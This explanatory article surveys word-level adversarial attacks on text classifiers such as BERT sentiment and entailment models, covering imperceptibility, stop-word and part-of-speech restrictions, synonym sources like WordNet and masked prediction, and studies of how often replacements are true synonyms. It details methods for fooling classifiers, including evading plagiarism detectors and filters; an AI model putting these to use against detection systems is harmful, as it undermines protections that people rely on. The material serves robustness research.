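# How text attacks are kept imperceptible: restrictions on allowed rewrites and limits on embedding distance

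## What would an imperceptible change to a text be?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err, although the correct answer should not have changed. The model under attack is called the victim model. Researchers first studied attacks on image classifiers, then on systems that process text, such as sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative, and entailment models, which decide whether one sentence follows from another.

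If an attacker edits a positive review and a sentiment classifier then labels it negative, the classifier has made a mistake only if the edited review is still positive. Image attacks keep the correct label the same by making changes too small to see. Text has no equally simple method, so text attacks have to preserve the correct label in another way.

### A panda and a film review

The best-known image example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to the photograph, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017). GoogLeNet's confidence was 60% for panda before the change and 99% for gibbon after it (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*). The size of the change to each pixel corresponded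 to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Such a small change works because it alters every pixel at once. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, pushing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. An image has many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to happen in them too.

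*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence. Anyone who sees the two phrases side by side notices the difference at once, but the reviewer's opinion is the same in both.

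### Why a small pixel distance passes for invisibility

Attacks on images measure the change with a norm, a single number for the overall size of the differences. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used norms. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit on it allows every pixel to change by up to the same amount. Carlini and Wagner call such norms "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance" and add that no metric is perfect.

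When the limit on changes to an image is very small, we hardly need psychology to argue that people won't notice them. An 8-bit image cannot record differences finer than 1/255 of its range, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences that the camera or file would have discarded. Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer can detect.

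Beyond that range, the use of the norm rests more on convention than on evidence. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27 of them. Half of the 27 used norms because other papers did, and a fifth assumed a good match with human perception without giving evidence. They then asked people to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice a difference from the original picture. For the 42 participants who passed the attention checks, the median strength at which a change to a photograph of a cat became noticeable was 62 when it affected 288 scattered colour values, and 37 when it affected 288 values around the cat's eyes. At equal strength, every pixel norm assigns these two changes the same size, so no pixel norm can account for the gap. Pixel norms can also be large for changes that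 are almost indistinguishable to people, such as a slight rotation or shift of an image, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022).

Pixel norms are still used largely because they are fast to compute. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that speed matters so much because an attack evaluates the distance a great many times. The pixel norm is a rough stand-in for perception, and it becomes doubtful unless the limit is tiny. Text doesn't have even a rough stand-in like this.

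### Every edit to a text is visible

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, explain that methods for attacking images do not transfer to text because they rely on small changes to many pixels going unnoticed, whereas all changes to text are perceptible. Words are also discrete. There is no word partway between "perfect" and "spotless" as there is a grey between two other greys, so an attacker cannot spread a change thinly over a review by moving each word slightly towards another. For the same reason, the attacker cannot compute a gradient (the direction in which a slight change of input would most affect the output) with respect to the words themselves.

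The closest thing to an imperceptible change to a text is swapping a character for a homoglyph, a character that looks like it, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". Some attacks do this, but most attacks on language models replace tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), and a reader can see these replacements.

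The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. "The film is not worth seeing" and "The film is now worth seeing" differ by one letter and give opposite advice. One of the reviews that Alzantot and colleagues attacked complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot". Their rewrite changes both uses of "terrible" to "horrific" and makes several other substitutions. This edit is much larger but keeps the complaint, yet the victim model's label changed from negative to positive.

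"Imperceptible" could mean two things for text. Visual imperceptibility requires that few characters or words change. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Semantic imperceptibility requires that the meaning stay the same, however many letters change. Replacing "not" with "now" meets only the visual requirement, and a thorough paraphrase meets only the semantic one. Attacks that add misspellings rely on the visual sense, in the hope that a reader will mentally correct the typos. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, describe a shift in the field from purely visual limits towards limits on semantic change. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, remarks that the field lacks consensus on what the word means, and treats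 preserved meaning as one common definition among several.

### Four requirements instead of one

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single idea of imperceptibility with four requirements that a rewrite may have to meet. For each requirement, the paper gives a rewrite of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates that requirement.

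| Requirement | What the rewrite must do | A rewrite that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Keep the meaning of the original | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | Introduce no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Stay close to the original character by character | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Look as though nobody has modified it | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

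The last example keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it fails because "gonna" entered the written record about two centuries after Shakespeare, so a reader may suspect tampering.

Which of the four requirements apply depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar. Someone distributing an illegal copy of a book, altered to escape a filter, doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the people who download it know about the alteration and don't mind. The setting also matters, since a sentence that would go unnoticed in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper.

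Semantics differs from the other three because preserving a text's meaning normally keeps the correct label fixed. Morris and colleagues describe an exception, a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve the meaning but change the correct label. For sentiment and entailment, the usual targets, preserving meaning is a reasonable safeguard, and most of the mechanisms in word-level attacks exist to enforce it.

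### The two-stage definition

Raina and Gales put the usual form of that machinery into a short definition. Write x for the original text, x̃ for the rewrite and F for the victim model, so that F(x) is the label it assigns to x. The rewrite counts as a successful adversarial example if

F(x) ≠ F(x̃), x̃ ∈ A, and G(x, x̃) ≤ ε.

The inequality on the left states that the label has changed. The other two conditions carry the burden of imperceptibility.

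The allowed set A contains all the rewrites of x that the attack's pre-transformation restrictions permit. Each restriction is a rule about which words may change or what may replace them, and applying it doesn't require measuring the distance between whole texts. For "Perfect performance by the actor", the rules might forbid changes to "by" and "the" and allow only synonyms elsewhere. A would then include "Spotless performance by the actor" but not "Awful performance by the actor".

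G, the distance proxy, is a computed estimate of how far the rewrite is from the original. The attack accepts a rewrite only if G is no greater than the threshold ε. A rewrite made entirely of permitted substitutions can still exceed ε, for instance because several small shifts in meaning have added up.

The border between the stages is partly conventional. Raina and Gales list a limit on the distance between a word and its replacement as a distance constraint, but one could equally treat it as part of the definition of A, because it restricts which words may replace another.

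Both stages are proxies for a human judgement that is impractical to collect while an attack is running. Suppose ten words of a review may change and each has eight possible replacements. Counting the option of leaving a word alone, the allowed set has 9¹⁰ members, about 3.5 billion. An attack examines only a tiny fraction of these, but that is still a lot for a human study. In one comparison by Morris and colleagues, one search method queried the victim model 77 times per review on average, and a more thorough one over 3,200 times. People can in principle take part in the search. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* asked participants to pick the candidates they preferred, but it worked with images. Attacks on text normally rely on the proxies during the search, and human readers, if there are any, check a sample afterwards.

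A proxy can reject a rewrite that a reader would have found faithful, which makes the victim model look more robust than it is. It can also accept a rewrite that changes the meaning, in which case the attack may report an error even though the model's output is correct for the new text.

### Turning texts into points

To compute G, an attack needs a way to measure the distance between texts. It usually uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word or a text. These numbers, usually hundreds of them, act as the coordinates of a point. Training arranges the points so that words or texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Embeddings can represent single words (word embeddings) or whole sentences and passages (sentence embeddings). Attacks that compare sentence embeddings mostly use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which dates from 2018. Several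 other word-level attacks, including the one by Alzantot and colleagues, limit the distance between individual words without computing sentence embeddings.

Two embeddings are usually compared by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows drawn from the origin to each embedding. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so a small distance means a small angle.

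This only partly restores something like the continuous space that images have and text lacks. An attacker still has to choose among actual words, and nearness in the space is a learned estimate of similarity, with no guarantee that a reader would agree. Evidence from images gives some reason for caution. Sen and colleagues also tested distances between a deep network's representations of pictures, and these did not fit human perception either. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that measures trained specifically to match human judgements of images often give the opposite result after changes that people cannot see.

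### The parts of an attack

The *TextAttack* paper presents an open-source software package of the same name, which rebuilds 16 published attacks out of interchangeable parts. Each attack has four:

- The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier this is usually any wrong label, or one particular wrong label.
- The constraints determine whether a rewrite is valid with respect to the original. Examples are a part-of-speech check, a grammar checker and a minimum cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.
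- The transformation generates candidate rewrites, for instance by swapping in words from a thesaurus.
- The search method decides which candidates to pursue. A greedy search changes the most influential words first, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rewrites from the more promising earlier ones.

The condition F(x) ≠ F(x̃) is a goal function. The transformation and the rule-like constraints together determine the allowed set A. A minimum similarity between sentence embeddings is the condition G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, expressed as a lower limit on similarity instead of an upper limit on distance. Raina and Gales's definition does not include the search method, which affects whether and how quickly an attack finds an acceptable rewrite, but not which rewrites are acceptable.

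The 16 attacks differ widely in their constraints. Some limit the number of altered words, some check part of speech, and some compare sentence embeddings. None has a constraint aimed specifically at avoiding suspicion. In Morris and colleagues' implementation, all 16 leave stop words unchanged. These are very common function words, such as "the" and "of", taken from a fixed list.

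## Which words is an attack forbidden to touch?

The simplest pre-transformation restrictions forbid an attack from changing certain words. A program can apply them before it looks up any replacements, because it needs only the original text, a position in it and a record of the edits so far. TextAttack's documentation describes rules that protect stop words, words the attack has already changed, short words, words late in a text and one part of a two-part input. Users can also specify positions or phrases to protect.

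The bans on changing stop words and on changing the same word twice are so common that people hardly count them as constraints. For example, a TextAttack tutorial proposes building an attack without any constraints "for now", and then includes both bans.

### Stop words

TextAttack loads the English stop-word list from NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit) unless the user supplies another. The stop-word rule applies only to attacks that swap single words. The developers consider it acceptable to paraphrase a whole phrase that contains stop words.

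The rule against changing stop words is mainly meant to protect grammar. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-level attack that later researchers often use as a baseline. TextFooler ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one changes the victim model's output, then removes stop words from the ranking to avoid "grammar destruction". *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes stop-word lists as approximating the set of words that have little influence on the model but are vital to a document's structure.

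Any protection of meaning is therefore largely a side effect and depends on which stop-word list the attack uses. These lists come from information retrieval, where software discards very common words because they reveal little about a document's topic. Attacks instead use them to decide which words to leave unchanged. The table below compares NLTK's list with the one in TextFooler's public code, which TextAttack reproduces. Each row shows a one-word change that alters the meaning and whether each list prevents it.

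| Kind of word | Original | Altered version | NLTK's list | TextFooler's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It is not dull" | "It is now dull" | Prevents | Prevents |
| Negation | "It never drags" | "It often drags" | Allows | Prevents |
| Pronoun | "The butler betrayed her" | "The butler betrayed him" | Prevents | Prevents |
| Quantifier | "It pleased few critics" | "It pleased many critics" | Prevents | Allows |
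| Quantifier | "It pleased many critics" | "It pleased few critics" | Allows | Allows |
| Number | "It lasts two hours" | "It lasts nine hours" | Allows | Allows |
| Name | "It is set in Paris" | "It is set in Rome" | Allows | Allows |
| Content word | "It lacks charm" | "It has charm" | Allows | Allows |

The NLTK and TextFooler stop-word lists both contain "no", "nor", "not" and most negative contractions, such as "isn't" and "won't". They also contain nearly all the personal pronouns and the quantifiers "all", "any", "both", "more" and "most". Only TextFooler's list has "never", "nobody", "none", "nothing" and "without". It includes "one" and "hundred" but not "two", and "cannot" but not "can't". Jin and colleagues derived their stop words from NLTK and another library, spaCy, but the list in the code is not the full combination of the two, since it lacks "few", "some" and "each", which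 are on NLTK's list.

Some of the gaps are deliberate, because the lists were made for other uses. The compilers of a very similar list for Snowball, a project that develops software for reducing words to their stems, left out "one", "every", "least", "less" and "many", though they noted that these are among the most common words in English. The omissions don't harm a search engine, but an attack that relies on such a list may turn "many" into "few".

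Capital letters can also let an attack change a forbidden word. TextAttack's stop-word rule compares words without converting them to lower case, while NLTK's list is in lower case. Unless some other step converts the text first, an attack can't change "not" but can change "Not" at the start of a sentence. This may explain an example in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023). *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* shows that BAE changed "I love sci-fi" to "Me enjoys sci-fi", although NLTK's list contains "i". BAE is an attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model (a model trained to predict hidden words from their context). Wang and colleagues responded by adding pronouns to the stop-word list of their own attack, LLM-Attack.

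Even a complete list of function words would leave most of the opinion in a review unprotected, because content words express it. In another BAE rewrite that Wang and colleagues show, "this silly film" becomes "this wonderful film", a change the stop-word rule allows. The rule also blocks some harmless changes, such as replacing "although" with "though".

### Variants of the stop-word rule

BERT-Attack also uses a masked language model, but according to Roth and colleagues, it bars stop words as replacements instead of protecting them in the original, as the ordinary rule does. A masked language model could easily change "It was really good" to "It was not good". The ordinary rule would permit this because "really" is on neither list, but BERT-Attack's rule forbids it. BERT-Attack's rule alone would permit the opposite change, from "It was not good" to "It was really good", so an attack needs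 both rules to block both changes. TextAttack's reconstruction of BERT-Attack lists the ordinary rule.

Other attacks restrict changes to certain word classes. Roth and colleagues cite one that changes only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and another that also changes adverbs. The first cannot change "never", an adverb, or "two", a numeral, even if neither is on a list of forbidden words. It can still change "lacks" and "silly".

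An attack on sentiment classifiers that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 leaves negations unchanged, along with any word it identifies as expressing sentiment. This should keep far more opinions intact, but it also prevents the attack from replacing "perfect" with "spotless", a change that preserves the meaning and does fool a classifier. The rule suits only sentiment tasks, since in other tasks the words that determine the correct label may not express sentiment.

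### Repeats, premises and positions

The rule against repeated changes prevents an attack from altering the same position twice, so that the meaning doesn't drift over several steps. In "She wore a simple dress", an attack might replace "simple" with "plain" and then "plain" with "drab". Each step looks reasonable, but together they turn a neutral description into an insult. The risk is greatest when an attack compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. The word-distance check in TextAttack's version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues works this way, according to the settings that Morris and colleagues list in the *TextAttack* paper. When repeats are banned, the previous word at any position is always the original word, so this comparison does not cause drift.

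At least 14 of the 16 attacks in the package use this rule. Roth and colleagues mention a looser form that lets an attack change the same word up to a fixed number of times. Neither form prevents a sentence from drifting as a whole, because ten words may each shift a little in the same direction.

An entailment classifier reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is playing an instrument", and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The input-field rule, which is specific to entailment tasks, prevents the attack from changing any word of the premise, so it can edit only the hypothesis. TextAttack's versions of TextFooler, the Alzantot attack and an attack based on particle swarm optimisation (a search in which many candidate rewrites share information about their best results) all include this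 rule.

The rule keeps the premise fixed while the hypothesis changes, which avoids the confusion of changing both at once. But it doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct. If "piano" replaces "instrument" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer entails it, and a classifier is right to change its answer.

A minimum word length stops an attack from changing short words. This makes most sense for attacks that add misspellings, because readers struggle to recover a short word from a misspelling, and the misspelling often produces a different word, as when "not" becomes "now". Pruthi and colleagues set such a limit in their attack, which imitates typing errors. Roth and colleagues describe another misspelling attack that alters only words of a certain length and avoids their first and last letters, and they class these rules as aids to readability. A minimum of four characters would happen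 to protect "not" and "bad", but an attack could still change "never" or "good".

A maximum word index prevents an attack from changing any word after a given position in the text. None of the 14 attacks whose settings Morris and colleagues list uses it. The limit doesn't clearly help preserve meaning, since a reader may care as much about the last sentence of a review as about the first. It more plausibly saves effort, because many models cut off long inputs, and changing the words that are cut off doesn't help the attack.

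### Names

LLM-Attack also has a rule for names. It runs spaCy's named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the names of people, places, companies and so on, and skips every word inside a marked name. Wang and colleagues added the rule after seeing attacks break names apart. BAE, for example, turned the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died", which changes what the review is about and is easy to notice. The rule protects only the names that the recogniser finds, and titles made of ordinary words are hard to recognise. Wang and colleagues tested the rule only together with several others, so they did not measure its separate effect.

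Not all attacks leave names alone. Roth and colleagues describe one that deliberately replaces a name with another of the same type, choosing one that is common in texts with a different label. If the attack changes "Paris" to "Rome" in a positive review of a film set in Paris, the review is still positive, so the correct sentiment label doesn't change. But the review now misstates where the film is set, so the rewrite fails a strict test of preserved meaning. Whether an attack may change names therefore depends on whether it must preserve only the correct label or everything the text says.

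### Part of speech and the number of changes

Unlike the rules above, part-of-speech matching can be applied only once there is a candidate replacement. A program called a tagger labels words as nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on, and the attack discards any candidate whose label differs from the original word's. TextAttack includes this check in its versions of TextFooler, BAE and HotFlip, the last of which uses the victim model's gradients. Jin and colleagues use the check to keep the grammar mostly intact. Roth and colleagues point out that it also helps with words that have several senses. In "a fair decision", for example, it rules out "carnival", which is a synonym only of the noun "fair".

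The part-of-speech check can't distinguish between word senses or opposites that share a part of speech. For example, "summer" and "winter" are both nouns, and "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. TextAttack's version of TextFooler is even less strict because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. It could accept "The long scenes boredom me" as a rewrite of "The long scenes bore me" unless another constraint ruled it out.

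Many attacks also cap the number of words they change. In TextAttack's versions, the cap is 20% of the words in a text for the Alzantot attack, 40% for BERT-Attack, 50% for an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, and two words for HotFlip. TextFooler and BAE have no cap. A 20% cap allows four changes in a 20-word review but 43 in a review of 215 words, the average length in the IMDB collection that Jin and colleagues used. A percentage cap can allow too few changes in very short texts, so TextAttack lets the user set a minimum number of changes that is allowed whatever the percentage.

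Caps on the number of changed words limit how many small shifts in meaning can add up, and they keep the rewrite looking like the original. They offer little protection against a single bad substitution, since one word can reverse a verdict.

### Where does the first stage end?

Researchers agree that the stop-word and repeat rules belong to the first stage, but disagree about part-of-speech matching, the caps and the source of the synonyms.

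| Rule | Morris and colleagues, 2020 paper | Current TextAttack documentation | Raina and Gales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words, repeats | Pre-transformation | Pre-transformation | Pre-transformation |
| Input field, word length, word index | Pre-transformation | Pre-transformation | Not listed |
| Part-of-speech matching | Grammaticality | Grammaticality | Pre-transformation |
| Source of synonyms | Part of the transformation | Part of the transformation | Pre-transformation |
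| Cap on changed words | Overlap | Pre-transformation | Distance |

TextAttack classifies rules by when the software applies them. Its pre-transformation rules run before the attack generates any replacements, so they cannot depend on what the replacement is. In the 2020 paper, the only rules of this kind concern positions and input fields. Raina and Gales instead group rules by whether they limit the kinds of edit available or measure how far the edited text is from the original. Under that grouping, part-of-speech matching and the choice of thesaurus both help define the allowed set A.

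An attack can apply the cap before or after it generates a replacement. It can count the words it has changed so far and stop at the limit, without examining the next replacement. It can also count the differences between the finished rewrite and the original, which makes the count a simple distance between the two texts. Both methods allow the same rewrites. When a paper reports its "pre-transformation constraints", a reader needs to know how it classifies constraints before concluding that an attack lacks a part-of-speech check or a cap.

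Rules about position determine where an attack may edit a sentence, but not what the edit does to it. Consider changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Awful performance by the actor". "Perfect" is not a stop word, a short word or a name, and the attack has changed it only once. "Perfect" and "awful" are both adjectives, and changing one word in five stays within even a 20% cap. Of the rules described so far, only the ban on changing sentiment words would stop this rewrite, but it would also stop the faithful change to "spotless". To exclude "awful" and still allow "spotless", an attack needs a restriction on which words may replace "perfect".

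## Where do the permitted replacements come from, and are they synonyms?

TextFooler found "spotless" among the words whose vectors lie closest to the vector for "perfect". Other attacks take replacements from a thesaurus or a language model. Each method produces a list of candidates for every word the attack may change, and these lists largely determine the allowed set A. Most of the candidates are not synonyms by a dictionary's standard, although papers on word-level attacks usually describe them that way.

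The table lists four common sources and an attack that uses each. The candidate count, k, is the number of replacements the attack considers for one word before filtering.

| Source of candidates | Attack | k | What determines the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonym sets | PWWS | No fixed number | The word alone |
| Nearest counter-fitted word vectors | TextFooler | 50 | The word alone |
| Masked-word prediction | BAE | 50 | The rest of the sentence, without the word |
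| Reconstruction of the unmasked sentence | BERT-Attack | 48 | The whole sentence, including the word |

### WordNet synonym sets

WordNet, a lexical database of English, divides each word's meanings into senses and lists synonyms for each sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with the verb "recommend". In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the verb means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". For the review, "commend" is therefore a matched-sense synonym, while "urge" and "advocate" are synonyms of the wrong sense, and changing the sentence to "I highly urge it" would mean it no longer expressed an opinion of the film.

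An attack could work out the sense first and then use only the synonyms for that sense. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) skips this step. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. For each word, PWWS collects all the synonyms in WordNet, whatever their sense. If the word is a name, it also adds another name, as in the earlier change from "Paris" to "Rome".
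2. It tries each candidate in the text and keeps the one that most reduces the victim model's probability for the correct label.
3. It gives each word a score that combines this reduction with the word's saliency, which is how far the probability falls when an unknown token takes the word's place. It then makes the replacements in order of score until the label changes.

For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", PWWS first lists "commend", "urge" and "advocate" as possible replacements. It then picks whichever lowers the classifier's confidence the most, so "commend" gets no preference for being closer in meaning. TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves out the replacement names, because choosing them requires the full dataset and its correct labels, but it uses WordNet in the same way.

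Ren and colleagues show some good replacements, such as "atomic" for "nuclear" in a news item about uranium. Others are doubtful. In a review that calls a film "funny as hell", PWWS replaced "funny" with "laughable", which people mostly use to mock.

*SemAttack* (2022) adds a filter to the WordNet lookup. It finds the most common part of speech among the synonyms that WordNet returns and keeps only those words. This removes some ungrammatical candidates, but it can't separate the senses of "recommend", because "commend", "urge" and "advocate" are all verbs. The filter also doesn't take the sentence into account, so it could keep the adjectives for "fair" when the sentence is about a carnival. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still takes its replacements from WordNet and compares its method to PWWS.

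### Nearest neighbours among word vectors

Word vectors offer candidates for far more words than a thesaurus covers, and they can be used to measure how close two words are. But ordinary word vectors, such as the widely used GloVe vectors, reflect the contexts in which words occur. "Fast" and "slow" both describe trains, computers and runners, so training places them close together. Roth and colleagues give this example and that of "east" and "west", and add that words for related but different things, such as "English", "American" and "Australian", also cluster. An attack on a sentiment classifier that used the nearest neighbours in such a space might well replace "good" with "bad".

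Counter-fitting adjusts trained word vectors to correct this, using a list of synonym pairs and a list of antonym pairs. As *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes it, the procedure pulls the words in each synonym pair together and pushes the words in each antonym pair apart, while trying to preserve the original distances between words so that a word's neighbours move with it.

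The synonym and antonym lists are short compared with the vocabulary. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for 76,427 words. Since each pair involves two words, a word had fewer than one listed synonym on average. If an attack uses a word's 50 nearest neighbours, nearly all of them must therefore come from the original word vectors, which place words close together when they appear in similar contexts.

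TextFooler takes the 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's vector. It then discards any whose similarity falls below a cut-off and applies its part-of-speech check. Jin and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.7, while Chiang and Lee list 0.5 for the version they studied. This cut-off applies to pairs of words and is separate from the later limit on the distance between whole texts.

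Even after counter-fitting, each word has a single vector, however many senses it has. "Commend" and "urge" can therefore both lie near "recommend", and an attack gets the same list of replacements for "recommend" in every sentence.

### Predictions from a language model

Replacements can also come from a masked language model such as BERT, which takes the rest of the sentence into account. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaces the word to be changed with a mask token and runs the model, which assigns a probability to every token that could fill the gap. BAE keeps the 50 most probable tokens as candidates. In the paper's example, "The restaurant service was poor", a method that considers only the word might replace "poor" with "broke", while a model that reads the sentence can suggest "terrible".

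Because the model no longer has the original word, it can propose replacements that fit the sentence but change its meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "The food was ___", "bad" fits as well as "good". This also explains how BAE could turn a "silly film" into a "wonderful film". BAE relies on a part-of-speech filter and a Universal Sentence Encoder check to remove such candidates.

BERT-Attack gives BERT the complete sentence, without masking the word it wants to change. BERT ranks likely tokens at every position, even where nothing is masked, and the attack takes the highest-ranked tokens at that word's position. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain this choice in *BERT-ATTACK* with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" were masked, "dog" would be just as fluent, but a model that can see "cat" should favour words related to it. Leaving the word visible also takes less computation,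 because a single run of BERT gives candidates for every position, while masking needs a new run for each word.

BERT splits rare words into pieces, so BERT-Attack has to combine predictions for the pieces. A word with t pieces and k predictions for each has kᵗ combinations, which is 2,304 for a two-piece word when k is 48. The attack ranks the combinations by the probability BERT assigns them and keeps the top k.

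BERT can suggest a word's antonym as a replacement even when the original word is in its input. Li and colleagues note that the model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove known antonyms.

Chiang and Lee swap the descriptions of these two attacks, saying that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE reconstructs it. The mix-up doesn't affect their counts below, which compare the two methods directly.

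### How many candidates are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee examined the replacements in a public collection of attack results that Yoo and colleagues had produced with TextAttack. The victim model was a BERT classifier that sorts AG News items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. PWWS fooled it on 4,140 items, a success rate of 57.25%, by replacing about 26,600 words.

For each swapped word, Chiang and Lee used a program from NLTK to identify its sense in the original sentence, then checked whether the replacement was in WordNet's set of synonyms for that sense. They found that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original sense and 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend". A table in the paper's appendix seems to cover the same words but gives slightly different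 figures, with 16.2% for the original sense and 73.2% for a different one. The appendix gives similar figures for attacks on three other classifiers, with 15.7% to 16.8% for the original sense.

The results can be hard to read or have a different meaning. In an item about a company, PWWS changed "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Another item described a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood, and the rewrite changed this to "analyzed his lineage". A reader could still file the second item under world news, so its label is correct even though its meaning has changed. Chiang and Lee count such a rewrite as invalid because they require rewrites to preserve meaning.

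PWWS changed about six words in each successful rewrite. If each replacement independently had a 20.2% chance of being a synonym that matched the original word's sense, all six would match in only about one rewrite in 15,000. The errors are surely not independent, but rewrites in which every replacement matches must still be rare.

These percentages describe the words that PWWS chose, which may not be representative of the candidates it chose from. PWWS favours the words that lower the classifier's confidence most, and a word with the wrong sense may do that better than one that keeps the meaning. For the other three sources, Chiang and Lee examined the candidates themselves. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News items, generated 30 candidates for each word from each source, and sorted them into five classes. The table gives the average number of candidates in each class.

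| Source | Matched-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| Masked prediction | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| Reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted vectors supplied about one matched-sense synonym for every four or five words, while masked prediction supplied about one for every twelve. Leaving the word visible helps, as Li and colleagues expected, but slightly raises the number of antonyms.

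One of the headlines reads "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The counter-fitted list for "team" contains "squad", but also "computer", "appliance" and "chore". The neighbours of "private" include "soldier", from the word's military sense. Masked prediction for "team" gives "company" along with "helicopter" and "planet", and reconstruction gives "crew" and "group" along with "weekend" and "ballot". TextFooler's final rewrite of the headline begins "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

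TextFooler's filters appear to have done little to improve the mix of candidates, based on the figures in the appendix. Of the 49,510 replacements TextFooler made in its attack on the same classifier, 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms, 3.3% were wrong-sense synonyms, 5.0% were other forms of the word and 90.9% were in the "others" class. In the unfiltered lists of 30, the shares were 0.7%, 3.4%, 5.2% and 90.7%. The comparison is rough because TextFooler considers 50 candidates rather than 30 and also selects for words that fool the classifier.

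### Can a similarity cut-off remove the bad candidates?

A cut-off on word similarity works only if good replacements lie closer to the original word than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this for counter-fitted vectors by mixing matched-sense synonyms with one type of bad replacement at a time and checking how well a cut-off could separate them.

Chiang and Lee measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. At a given cut-off, precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that are accepted. Varying the cut-off traces the curve, and the area under it summarises performance across all cut-offs. Perfect separation gives an area of 1. They give 0.5 as the value for random guessing, which is correct when the two types are equally common.

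| Matched-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting pushes apart pairs that WordNet lists as antonyms, and Chiang and Lee also took their test antonyms from WordNet. The near-perfect result for antonyms is therefore mainly evidence that counter-fitting did what it was designed to do, and weaker evidence that it separates opposites WordNet doesn't list.

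The score of 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms is to be expected when each word has a single vector. The similarity between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in every sentence, so a cut-off can't separate the sentences where "urge" fits from those where it doesn't.

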